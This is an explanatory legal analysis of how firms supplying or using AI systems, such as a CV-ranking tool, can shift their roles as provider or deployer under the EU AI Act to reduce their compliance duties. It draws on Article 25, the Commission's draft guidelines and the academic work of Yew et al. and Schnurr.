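# How firms in AI value chains choose their legal role to shed safety obligations

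## Why a firm's legal role decides what it owes

A role-based regime is a law that assigns duties according to the legal role a firm holds in supplying or using a product. Safety law has long worked this way. For example, the manufacturer of a machine must design and test it, and the factory that runs it must train its workers. Lawmakers have applied the same approach to artificial intelligence (AI), where a finished product often combines the work of several firms. A firm can influence what it owes because its role depends partly on facts it can arrange, such as whose name appears on the product, what the sales material promises and which company makes the last technical change.

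### Three firms behind one hiring tool

A tool that ranks job applicants may involve three firms. A model developer trains a general-purpose AI model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many different systems. An integrator, meaning a firm that builds someone else's model or system into its own product, adds instructions, a scoring scheme and an interface, and sells the result as a CV-ranking tool. An employer buys the tool, and its recruiters look at the ranking when they decide whom to interview.

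The model developer chooses the training data and knows the most about the model's general weaknesses, but it usually does not know which employers will rely on the model, or for which jobs. The integrator decides what earns a high score and can test the tool on sample CVs, but it can examine little of the model's inner workings and rarely learns what happened to the applicants. The employer knows the vacancy, the applicants and its recruiters' habits, but it sees only the scores and very little about how they were produced.

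Suppose the tool ranks women with career breaks below men with the same skills. The fault might lie in the text the developer used to train the model, the past hiring decisions the integrator used to tune its scores, or the employer's job description, which asked for unbroken experience. It may well lie in a mixture of these, and no firm has enough information to find out alone. There is good reason to divide duties between the firms, since each can fix things the others cannot, but uncertainty about the fault also gives each a plausible reason to blame the other two.

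The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the three firms different roles. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The model developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the integrator is the provider of a system. The employer is a deployer because it uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes.

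The integrator has the heaviest obligations because its product's intended purpose makes it a high-risk AI system, the category subject to the Act's strictest product duties. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the standard examples of high risk. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, a tool that matches CVs to job descriptions and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision.

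The integrator must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. This is a check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, and the provider often does it itself. The employer's duties concern how the tool is used. They include telling the people affected that AI is in use and assigning competent staff to oversee it, according to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) on the law blog Data Protection Report. The model developer must document its model, pass certain information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm.

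These assignments can change even if applicants' experience stays the same. An employer that puts its own brand on the tool, substantially modifies it, or builds its own CV-sifting agent can become a provider.

Other bodies of law reach the same firms and sort them differently:

- EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on the processor, who acts on the controller's instructions.
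- Product liability law makes the manufacturer of a defective product compensate the people it injures, usually without proof of carelessness. A software firm therefore gains if it can show that it supplied a service, or that another firm made the product.
- US anti-discrimination statutes such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bind employers and employment agencies. Courts have to decide whether a software vendor can count as either, or as the employer's agent.
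- US consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices whatever a firm calls itself. Some statutes in this family still turn on a role, among them the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which binds the "consumer reporting agencies" that gather information on people for employers and lenders.

A firm can hold several of these roles at once. The integrator may be a provider under the AI Act and argue without contradiction that it is only a processor under the GDPR. A claimed role is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which law it falls under.

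### Three ways to shed a duty

The easiest way for a firm to change its legal role is to describe itself differently. The integrator keeps selling the same tool to the same customers, but in its contract and on its website it now calls the tool an aid for "organising" applications and states that the employer alone makes decisions. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, report a similar case under data protection law, in which Microsoft deflected a duty to give students information about their data by arguing that the students' school was the controller. Such an argument should succeed or fail on who really decides how the data are used, but it can work for years if nobody with access to the facts checks.

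Restructuring goes further, because the firm changes what it does. Our integrator might stop selling a finished ranking tool and instead sell one module that reads CVs and another that compares texts, leaving the employer to connect them. It could then argue that it supplied only components and that the employer built the system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, modules configured to work together for a high-risk purpose count as a single system, and a module loses any exemption it might have had on its own. Functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision can stay outside that system. This determines whether the assembled kit is high-risk, but not who counts as its provider.

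A firm can also keep its legal role and shift the cost to another firm by contract. The integrator remains the provider, but its terms require the employer to test for bias and to indemnify the integrator, which means covering its losses from specified claims. An authority can still fine the integrator. But because the employer covers those losses, the integrator has less reason to spend money on repairing the scoring scheme, even though it is the firm best placed to do so. The employer cannot inspect how the scheme works.

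Contracts between these firms can have a legitimate purpose. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firm that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its obligations.

The right response depends on which of these a firm has done. If the firm has described its role falsely, an authority can refute the description by checking the facts. If the firm has restructured, its new description may be true, so the authority may need a better rule. If the firm has shifted cost by contract, the question is what two companies may settle between themselves when the person at risk, here the job applicant, had no part in the negotiation and is not a party to the contract.

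### Avoision

Lawyers distinguish lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion. Much of the conduct at issue here falls between the two. Yew and colleagues call it "avoision", a term already used by scholars of copyright, labour and employment law for conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Their study includes only behaviour that complies with the letter of the AI Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm, for instance by lowering compliance costs.

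The first criterion excludes misstating the facts. An integrator that sells a ranking tool but tells the authorities it sells a filing system is engaged in evasion, in the ordinary sense of the word. The third criterion is easy to meet, since bringing some systems into compliance could cost up to €400,000, according to estimates cited by Yew and colleagues.

Most disputes will be about the second. The Act has two declared aims, to protect people and to promote innovation, and a firm that moves into a lighter role can usually say that it serves one of them. It helps to check whether the risk to people fell along with the firm's duties. If the integrator drops ranking altogether and sells software that only converts CVs into a standard file format, it sheds most of its duties, but this is not a problem because a machine no longer judges applicants' merit. The Commission's draft guidelines treat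 such conversion as a merely preparatory task. But if the kit of parts produces the same ranking as the old tool, applicants bear the same risk and a less expert firm is now responsible for it.

Yew and colleagues sort avoision into three tiers, by how much of the Act still binds the firm afterwards.

In the outermost tier, the firm tries to leave the Act's scope. The precedent comes from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but were not covered by the rules. The AI counterpart is a "human veneer", in which a firm places a person between the software and the decision, then argues that the software only advises and so is not an autonomous AI system. This argument looks weak for a CV-ranking tool, because the Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations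 among such systems' outputs, and under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose.

The middle tier is exemptions. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in international whaling rules, and Yew and colleagues expect some AI firms to use the Act's exemptions for research and open-source releases in a similar way. The open-source exemption would be of little use to the integrator because it doesn't cover high-risk systems. A model developer could benefit more, since open-source release removes some of the duties on general-purpose models below the "systemic risk" class.

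In the last tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies and looks for a lighter category within it. Yew and colleagues compare this to Chrysler's design of a small 2001 car so that US regulators would class it as a light truck, a category with less burdensome environmental rules. The AI Act offers three sets of categories: the type of AI, the level of risk and the role of the firm. The main concern here is manoeuvring over the role, which they call "finger-pointing", though the tiers overlap in practice. For example, a developer that presents an educational product as a general-purpose model changes the type of AI, and also makes it more likely that someone downstream will become the provider of the high-risk system.

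Yew and colleagues say they were mostly predicting, so their taxonomy is best read as a list of strategies to look for. When they wrote in 2025, firms were still working out their response to the Act and little avoision under it had been documented, so they relied on examples involving crops, whales and cars. They add that no court had yet interpreted the Act, and that some of the strategies they describe might prove implausible once courts do.

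### When the AI Act's duties begin

The timetable explains much of that silence, because in July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against general-purpose model providers |
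| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, recruitment among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published and that the rest are still in development.

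For the CV-ranking tool, the model developer therefore already answers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, while the integrator and the employer have about a year before their high-risk duties start. The rule under which a deployer or another firm can become a provider is also postponed. In the meantime, the integrator can put pressure on the developer by reporting alleged infringements through a channel that, according to EUbusiness, the AI Office has opened for firms that build on general-purpose models.

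Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules for it start to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. An integrator that sells to private employers therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to describe every later update as minor.

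The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no authority can have enforced them against an integrator or an employer. Enforcement against model developers began four months ago. Most of the evidence on how firms choose their roles therefore comes from laws that have applied for longer, above all the GDPR and American employment and consumer law. This evidence shows which arguments firms make when a role is burdensome, and how courts and regulators have responded. It is a weaker guide to whether the same arguments will succeed under the AI Act, because the Act's definitions are worded differently. With the Act's main duties still a long way off, the shortage of recorded cases does not show that firms have accepted the roles it gives them.

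## Provider or deployer under the EU AI Act

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a firm is the provider of a system only if it develops the system or has it developed, and also places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) explains that placing on the market means the first supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the firm's own use.

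A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, so when a recruiter uses a tool that ranks candidates at work, the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own vacancies and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

Neither definition requires technical knowledge. A supermarket chain with no engineers can be the provider of a system it commissioned and branded, and the engineers who wrote the code may be neither provider nor deployer.

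### The gap between the two roles

Article 16 lists the provider's obligations for a high-risk system, and Article 26 lists the deployer's. The main ones compare as follows.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design and use | Makes the system meet the Act's requirements on risk management, accuracy and robustness | Follows the provider's instructions for use |
| Data | Checks the data used for training and testing | Keeps input data relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
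| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people to oversee it |
| Before first use | Completes the conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system | Informs workers and their representatives, if it is an employer using the system at work |
| Afterwards | Corrects or withdraws a system that does not conform | Monitors the system, suspends use if it sees a serious risk and reports it |
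| Records | Keeps the technical documentation for ten years | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

Most of the provider's work requires access to the system's internals, but an employer can meet most of its duties as a deployer with a manual, a trained recruiter and a log file. The burden of proof differs too. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text, which requires the provider to demonstrate that the system conforms whenever an authority makes a reasoned request.

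From 2 December 2027, some deployers must also assess how their use of a system may affect people's fundamental rights. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers, so an ordinary private employer does not have to do so. In a notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invited comments on a draft form until 15 January 2027.

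### How another firm becomes the provider

The provider role can pass to a different firm after the first sale. The amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. Under its first paragraph, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the Article 16 duties if, with a system already on the market or in service, it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system.
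- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk.

A firm can become a provider by rebranding a system, without making any technical change. An HR consultancy that buys a ranking tool, swaps the logo and sells the tool to its clients becomes the provider of a system it may never have tested. The rule is less harsh than it sounds, because the clients and the authorities see only the consultancy's name and would otherwise have to find out which company is responsible for the product.

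The rebranding rule, however, applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". This could mean that the consultancy and the original vendor can agree that the vendor keeps the provider's duties, in which case an authority would have to pursue the vendor. It could also mean that their agreement settles only who does the work and who pays for it, and that the authority could still hold the consultancy responsible.

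The wording favours the first reading. "The obligations" most naturally means the Article 16 duties that the same sentence imposes, and two companies would not need a statute's permission to divide work. But the first reading defeats much of the rule's purpose, because an authority would have to see a private contract to know which firm to address, and Article 25 does not require the firms to disclose it. This reading is also hard to reconcile with the Article's next paragraph, which releases the original provider whenever a system is rebranded. Unless a court held that the contract also blocks this release, the duties would rest with a vendor that is no longer the provider. The European Commission repeats the phrase in a footnote to its draft guidelines on high-risk classification but does not choose between the readings.

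The other two rules contain no such wording. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider regardless of the contract, though the contract may still determine who bears the cost.

A substantial modification is a change after market release that was not foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced on a European Commission page, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. When a system keeps learning in use, changes in its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

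Schnurr traces the idea to older EU product law. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, an altered product counts as new if three conditions are met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, the hazard is different or the risk is higher, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under the guide, firms also do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. A customer that has just become a provider can skip those tests only if it has the original results.

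Whoever makes the substantial modification must assess the system again. The original provider keeps its role if it makes the modification, but a customer that makes it takes over as provider.

The rule on changed purpose matters most for general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses such a system, sends it a job description and CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it has made no technical change to the assistant.

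Schnurr then supposes that the company licenses the assistant for all its staff. HR employees still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. If the threshold is low, many ordinary users of chat assistants would have to carry out a conformity assessment, but if it is high, a firm could use software to compare candidates every day and remain outside the high-risk rules because no manager ever decided to use the assistant for hiring.

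### What the first provider still owes

When any of the three rules makes another firm the provider, Article 25(2) says the original firm is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". The release covers only that system, so if one of a vendor's fifty customers substantially modifies its copy, the vendor remains the provider for the other forty-nine.

The released firm must cooperate closely with the new provider. Since 2024 the Act has required it to supply the necessary information, the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect, and other help, above all for the conformity assessment. Schnurr, writing shortly before the final text of the Digital Omnibus, objected that the scope of this duty remained undetermined and asked which documents and what kinds of access it covered. The Omnibus goes some way to answering. As the European Commission displays the amended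 paragraph, the duty now includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The item on failure modes may be the most useful, since a customer can rarely discover from outside that, for example, a ranking tool misreads CVs with gaps. But the duty covers only known failures, so a vendor that did little testing will have few to disclose. The Article also protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but does not specify what happens when the documentation a new provider needs is itself a trade secret. The first provider has no duty to cooperate if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

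A more basic problem is that the first provider may not know its role has ended. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the firm that modifies a system to notify the original provider. A new provider must register its high-risk system in an EU database, but a customer that thinks it has made a routine adjustment will not register anything. Vendors that supply a general-purpose system to many customers over the internet may find it impossible to track every use.

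The two firms' interests also change over time. Before any complaint, the customer has every reason to call its changes minor, and the vendor has little reason to ask about them. After a discrimination complaint, the vendor gains if the same changes are found to have been substantial, because it was then no longer the provider when the harm occurred. An authority should give more weight to the vendor's documentation from before the complaint than to its later description of the customer's changes.

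### White-label and commissioned systems

In white-label resale, one firm makes a product and another sells it under its own brand. Article 25 directly covers the case where a vendor already sells a ranking tool under its own name and a recruitment agency then rebrands it. The agency becomes the provider, the vendor must cooperate, and the article's provision on contracts applies.

The position is less clear if the vendor never sells under its own name and supplies only agencies that do. The vendor has developed the system but has not marketed it under its own name. The agency has marketed it under its own name, but it bought a finished product and did not really have one developed. Read literally, Article 3 fits neither of them. A court would probably close the gap, and it has two ways to do so:

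- It could read "has a system developed" generously, so that the agency is the provider from the start. Nobody then held the role earlier, so there is no first provider with a duty to cooperate under Article 25(2).
- It could treat the vendor's delivery to the agency as the first supply for distribution. The tool is then already on the market when the agency adds its logo, and the rebranding rule applies along with the rest of Article 25.

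The agency is the provider on both routes. The routes differ in whether the agency can demand the vendor's documentation under the Act, and in whether it can use a contract to leave the duties with the vendor.

Roles are harder to assign when a firm commissions a system. Suppose a supermarket chain hires a software contractor to build a CV-ranking system for the chain's own recruiters. The chain is both provider and deployer, because it had the system developed and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. The contractor did all the technical work, but it may have no role under the wording of Article 3, because it did not market the system under its own name and does not use it.

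This result can be defended, because the chain chose the purpose, set the budget and decides whether to switch the system on, and the law gives it a strong reason to hire a careful contractor. But the chain may be unable to judge the contractor's work. It also became the provider under Article 3, not through any of the three rules in Article 25, so the contractor owes it no cooperation under Article 25(2). Suppliers' separate duty to conclude a written agreement with the provider might help, but it covers things the provider uses or integrates in a high-risk system, and a complete system built to order doesn't fit that description well. The chain would be wise to use the contract to secure the documentation, the test results and continuing access before the contractor leaves.

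A contractor that claims to have no role should be able to show that the client set the purpose, that its name is not on the product, and that it built the system only for that client. If it has sold nearly the same code to several supermarkets, it looks more like a vendor with a product on the market.

### A recruitment tool that keeps changing

Schnurr tests the distinction between provider and deployer on the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor assessed the system only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer's HR department later also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends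 who would fit the position.

Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. Promotion is a separate high-risk use in the Act's list, and the new data and the video feature may alter the system's performance and risks. The retailer would therefore become the provider. Schnurr then varies the facts one at a time and leaves most of the answers open.

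In one variant, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the tool for all its vacancies, including managers. The purpose has widened within a single listed use, and Schnurr asks the Commission to clarify how much widening is too much. The retailer can also argue that the definition requires a change to the system, and the software is unchanged. On that view, the retailer has only ignored the instructions for use, which breaches one of a deployer's duties but does not give it all of a provider's, so it may well prefer to admit to misuse. Recital 128 supports the opposite view, because it treats a system as new whenever its intended purpose changes, without requiring a technical change.

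In another variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. The special rule for systems that keep learning may not help the retailer, because Recital 128 describes such systems as adapting automatically, and here the HR department decides to retrain. The retailer would do better to rely on the general definition and show that the vendor planned for yearly retraining. The vendor's assessment should then set a limit on how far results may shift between groups before someone has to intervene. Without such a limit, it is hard to argue that anyone assessed the change in advance.

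The retailer might instead leave the data alone and use the vendor's configuration screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing any code. The screen is good evidence that the vendor foresaw adjustments, but not that it tested every setting. A vendor that lets customers give any weight to unbroken employment, but has assessed only the default settings, leaves the most consequential choice to the firm that knows least about its effects. That vendor should not be able to call the retailer a provider for using a control that the vendor built and advertised.

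Finally, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the system's predictive accuracy changes significantly. The retailer remains a deployer because it has done nothing. The vendor was already the provider, and whether it must repeat the conformity assessment depends on what the first one anticipated. But if the retailer had put its own brand on the tool, it would be the provider, and an overnight upgrade by the vendor could oblige it to reassess a system whose new model it has never seen. A firm that rebrands a tool should therefore insist on advance notice of upgrades and the right to refuse them.

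Schnurr also describes a case in which risk changes although no firm has substantially modified anything. A hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, the second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward, and the fourth helps to allocate beds. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patient data, as its documentation said it would, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the dosing and alarm systems may receive inputs outside the range that their vendors tested. Article 25 does not make anyone the provider of the combination merely because the first vendor updated its own part.

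### The breadth of the first assessment

Most of these answers depend on a document the provider writes before its first sale. Schnurr therefore describes the scope of the first conformity assessment as a strategic choice for the provider, because it determines which firms in the chain will have to reassess the system later.

Suppose the vendor of the recruitment tool tests the ranking for every type of retail job, sets limits for yearly retraining and tries out a range of scoring weights. This costs more at the start, but customers can then make any change the assessment covers and remain deployers, while the vendor remains the provider and answers for the results. If the vendor instead assesses only entry-level jobs at the default settings, it saves money, and a customer that goes beyond those conditions risks becoming the provider. If that happens, the vendor is no longer the provider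 of that customer's system under Article 25(2).

A narrow assessment is honest if the product matches it. A vendor that has tested its tool only on applications for shop-floor jobs should not certify it for choosing executives, and customers who stay within the limits get a system that someone has properly checked. But if the vendor's interface lets customers retrain the tool and choose the weights freely, and its sales staff recommend both, a narrow assessment moves duties to customers without reducing the risk to applicants. Fifty retailers would each have to carry out an assessment that the vendor could have done once, with better access to the model.

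A vendor might describe future changes so vaguely that every update counts as foreseen and none triggers a new assessment. Schnurr says the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, which implies that the assessment has to set limits. Small updates can also add up to a different system even when each is insignificant. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial one, though this would add to firms' compliance burden.

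Schnurr generally wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that firms do not delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. The concern is reasonable, but his position also suits large technology companies. CERRE discloses that the series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and states that these members bear no responsibility for its contents.

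### Guidance on the open cases

Official guidance could settle many of these cases. Schnurr proposes lists of changes that count as substantial and changes that do not, and points to EU guidance on medical device software, which combines worked examples with a flowchart. Another model is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The test in that draft is whether an update creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate.

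The European Commission stated in its draft classification guidelines that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when each of the three rules applies. A Commission list of planned guidance also includes a document on substantial modification. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a January notice on a Commission website, announced plans to develop a broad range of practical guidance during 2026. Neither the Article 25 guidelines nor the substantial modification document seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

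Vendors that plan to sell recruitment tools under the high-risk rules in December 2027 are therefore probably deciding the scope of their assessments now, without knowing what limits the Commission will set in its guidelines. The guidelines will not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

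## Intended purpose and the exclusion of high-risk uses

A general-purpose assistant may be able to rank job applicants, but this ability alone does not make it a high-risk system under the AI Act. For recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III, classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore influences its own legal obligations by how it describes the system.

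If systems were classified by what they can do, almost every capable assistant would be high-risk, because a model that summarises contracts can also compare CVs. The provider also has to classify its system before the first sale, when it has no customers to study. But classifying by intended purpose gives the provider an opportunity to avoid high-risk status through how it describes the system. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the firm's technology specialist Wesley Horion says that this description will directly determine the system's regulatory status.

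The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Such misuse does not make a system high-risk, but if the system is high-risk for another reason, the provider's risk management must cover it. For example, the vendor of a tool that ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs has to consider that an HR department might also use it to choose managers. By contrast, the vendor of an office assistant can argue that ranking applicants is misuse, so the high-risk duties do not apply.

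### What one line in the terms can do

Suppose the assistant's terms forbid customers to use it for recruitment, but a retailer that licenses it writes a prompt that ranks CVs and gives the prompt to its recruiters. The retailer has changed the assistant's intended purpose and, under Article 25(1)(c), becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The retailer must now complete a conformity assessment for a system whose model and training data it has never seen. The vendor still collects the subscription fee but has no high-risk duties. The vendor may also lack the information the retailer needs, because firms that sell assistants often build them on another firm's model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models.

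A vendor can still exclude a use in good faith. If it has never tested its assistant on job applications, it has good reason to forbid that use, and applicants are safer if customers obey. The exclusion becomes a way to shed duties when the vendor expects customers to ignore it and is willing to take their money for the forbidden use.

### The last sentence of Article 25(2)

When a customer becomes the provider, Article 25(2) releases the first provider from that role and requires it to help the new provider. But the paragraph "shall not apply" if the first provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

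Taken literally, these words stop the whole paragraph from applying, including the sentence that releases the first provider. A vendor that forbade use in recruitment would then remain a provider of the retailer's system, while a vendor that said nothing about it would be released. It would be strange for a legislature to treat the more careful vendor worse.

The rest of the sentence supports a narrower reading. It provides that the first provider "therefore" has no obligation to cooperate or hand over documentation, but does not address who holds the provider role. Schnurr likewise reads the sentence as waiving only the cooperation duties. This reading is probably right, although no court has ruled on it.

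The literal reading might also change less than it appears to. The Article 16 duties bind providers of high-risk systems, and the vendor's assistant was not high-risk when the vendor sold it. An authority would have to argue that the retailer's ranking tool is still the same "specific AI system", so that the vendor remains its provider after it becomes high-risk. Both firms would then owe the duties. That argument may appeal to an authority that finds the retailer cannot explain how the model works, but the word "therefore" counts against it.

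When the Digital Omnibus amended the paragraph in July 2026, it kept the opening words of the sentence but extended the end, which had mentioned only documentation, to cover cooperation as well. It also made the duty that a clear exclusion avoids more demanding, so such an exclusion is now worth more to a vendor.

Schnurr identifies several gaps in the exception. The Act does not specify where the restriction must appear or whether the vendor must back it with technical safeguards. Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between component suppliers and the provider, has no equivalent exception, so it is also unclear how the two provisions fit together. If the retailer builds the assistant into a larger recruitment tool, the vendor might owe help that it would not owe if recruiters used the assistant directly.

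Recital 85, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives the retailer some support. Under it, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation" (DATUREX, *Recital 85*). Article 25(2) makes such an exception, but Article 25(4) does not, so a component vendor should probably have to help. In practice, a vendor that is serious about excluding high-risk uses will refuse to sign the agreement, and the retailer should treat that refusal as a reason not to build the tool.

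### When an exclusion fails

The European Commission addressed empty exclusions in paragraph 12 of its draft classification guidelines of 19 May 2026. Under that paragraph, the intended purpose of a general-purpose system includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales literature and technical documents.

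A provider cannot exclude high-risk uses just by prohibiting them in its terms if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes them. A vendor would fail this test if its terms prohibited use in recruitment but its website offered a template for shortlisting candidates. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

If the exclusion fails, recruitment was within the intended purpose all along, so the retailer has not modified that purpose and remains a deployer. Combining paragraph 12 with Article 25 gives the following results for a retailer that uses the assistant to rank applicants.

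| The vendor's materials | The vendor | The retailer |
|---|---|---|
| All of them clearly exclude high-risk uses, recruitment among them | Owes no high-risk duties and, on the narrower reading, no help | Provider |
| They describe a narrow purpose, such as drafting advertisements, and set no limit on conversion to high-risk uses | Must cooperate with the retailer | Provider |
| The terms exclude recruitment, but sales examples show candidate ranking | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
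| They promote the assistant for any office task and exclude nothing | Provider of a high-risk system, if ranking was feasible and foreseeable | Deployer |

The retailer's role may therefore depend on advertisements it has never seen. It would benefit from keeping copies of the vendor's product pages, demonstrations and sales emails from the time of purchase, since a vendor can edit its website after a complaint.

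One objection to paragraph 12 is that it stretches the definition. Article 3(12) refers to what the provider specifies, and a provider that has not mentioned recruitment has arguably specified nothing about it. The draft also uses foreseeability as evidence of purpose, although the Act uses the same idea to define misuse. But a vendor that advertises an assistant for every office task has made a statement that covers recruitment. Paragraph 12's reading seems fair when the marketing is broad, but weaker when the provider simply doesn't mention recruitment.

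The paragraph may also perversely encourage every vendor to add exclusions and remove hiring from its examples, if a vendor that excludes nothing risks becoming the provider of a high-risk system. Customers who keep using the assistant for hiring would then become providers, often without realizing it. Authorities can prevent this only by examining how the product works and how the vendor sells it, as well as whether the vendor's documents are consistent.

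The Commission does not seem to have adopted the final guidelines by early December 2026, so paragraph 12 is still a proposal. The consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July, and according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

Leading developers have often set conditions on high-stakes uses instead of forbidding them. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, credit and medicine. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy listed résumé screening and creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, and required review by a qualified professional for consumer-facing products. A customer that ranks CVs and has a recruiter check the results can comply with such conditions. The conditions are therefore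 poor evidence that the developer has excluded recruitment, and would tend to support the view that recruitment is part of the intended purpose.

Marketing to a sector is not conclusive either. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial services in July 2025, and both companies launched products for healthcare organisations in January 2026. These launches make it hard to argue that finance or health is wholly outside the products' purpose. But research for investors differs from assessing a person's creditworthiness, as summarising a patient's notes does from emergency triage. An authority has to compare the advertised task with the specific use in the Act.

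### The older test in medical device law

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with similar claims for decades. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer says on the label, in the instructions, in promotional materials and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice considered a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain, which the manufacturer said it did not intend for medical use. The Court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its intended purpose is medical, so the ability to record brain activity did not by itself make the system a medical device.

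US law allows regulators to look beyond a firm's statements about what its device is for. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the firm responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from the firm's statements, the device's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. If a company labels a product "for research only" but sells it mainly to clinics, regulators can treat those sales as evidence that the company intends it for clinical use.

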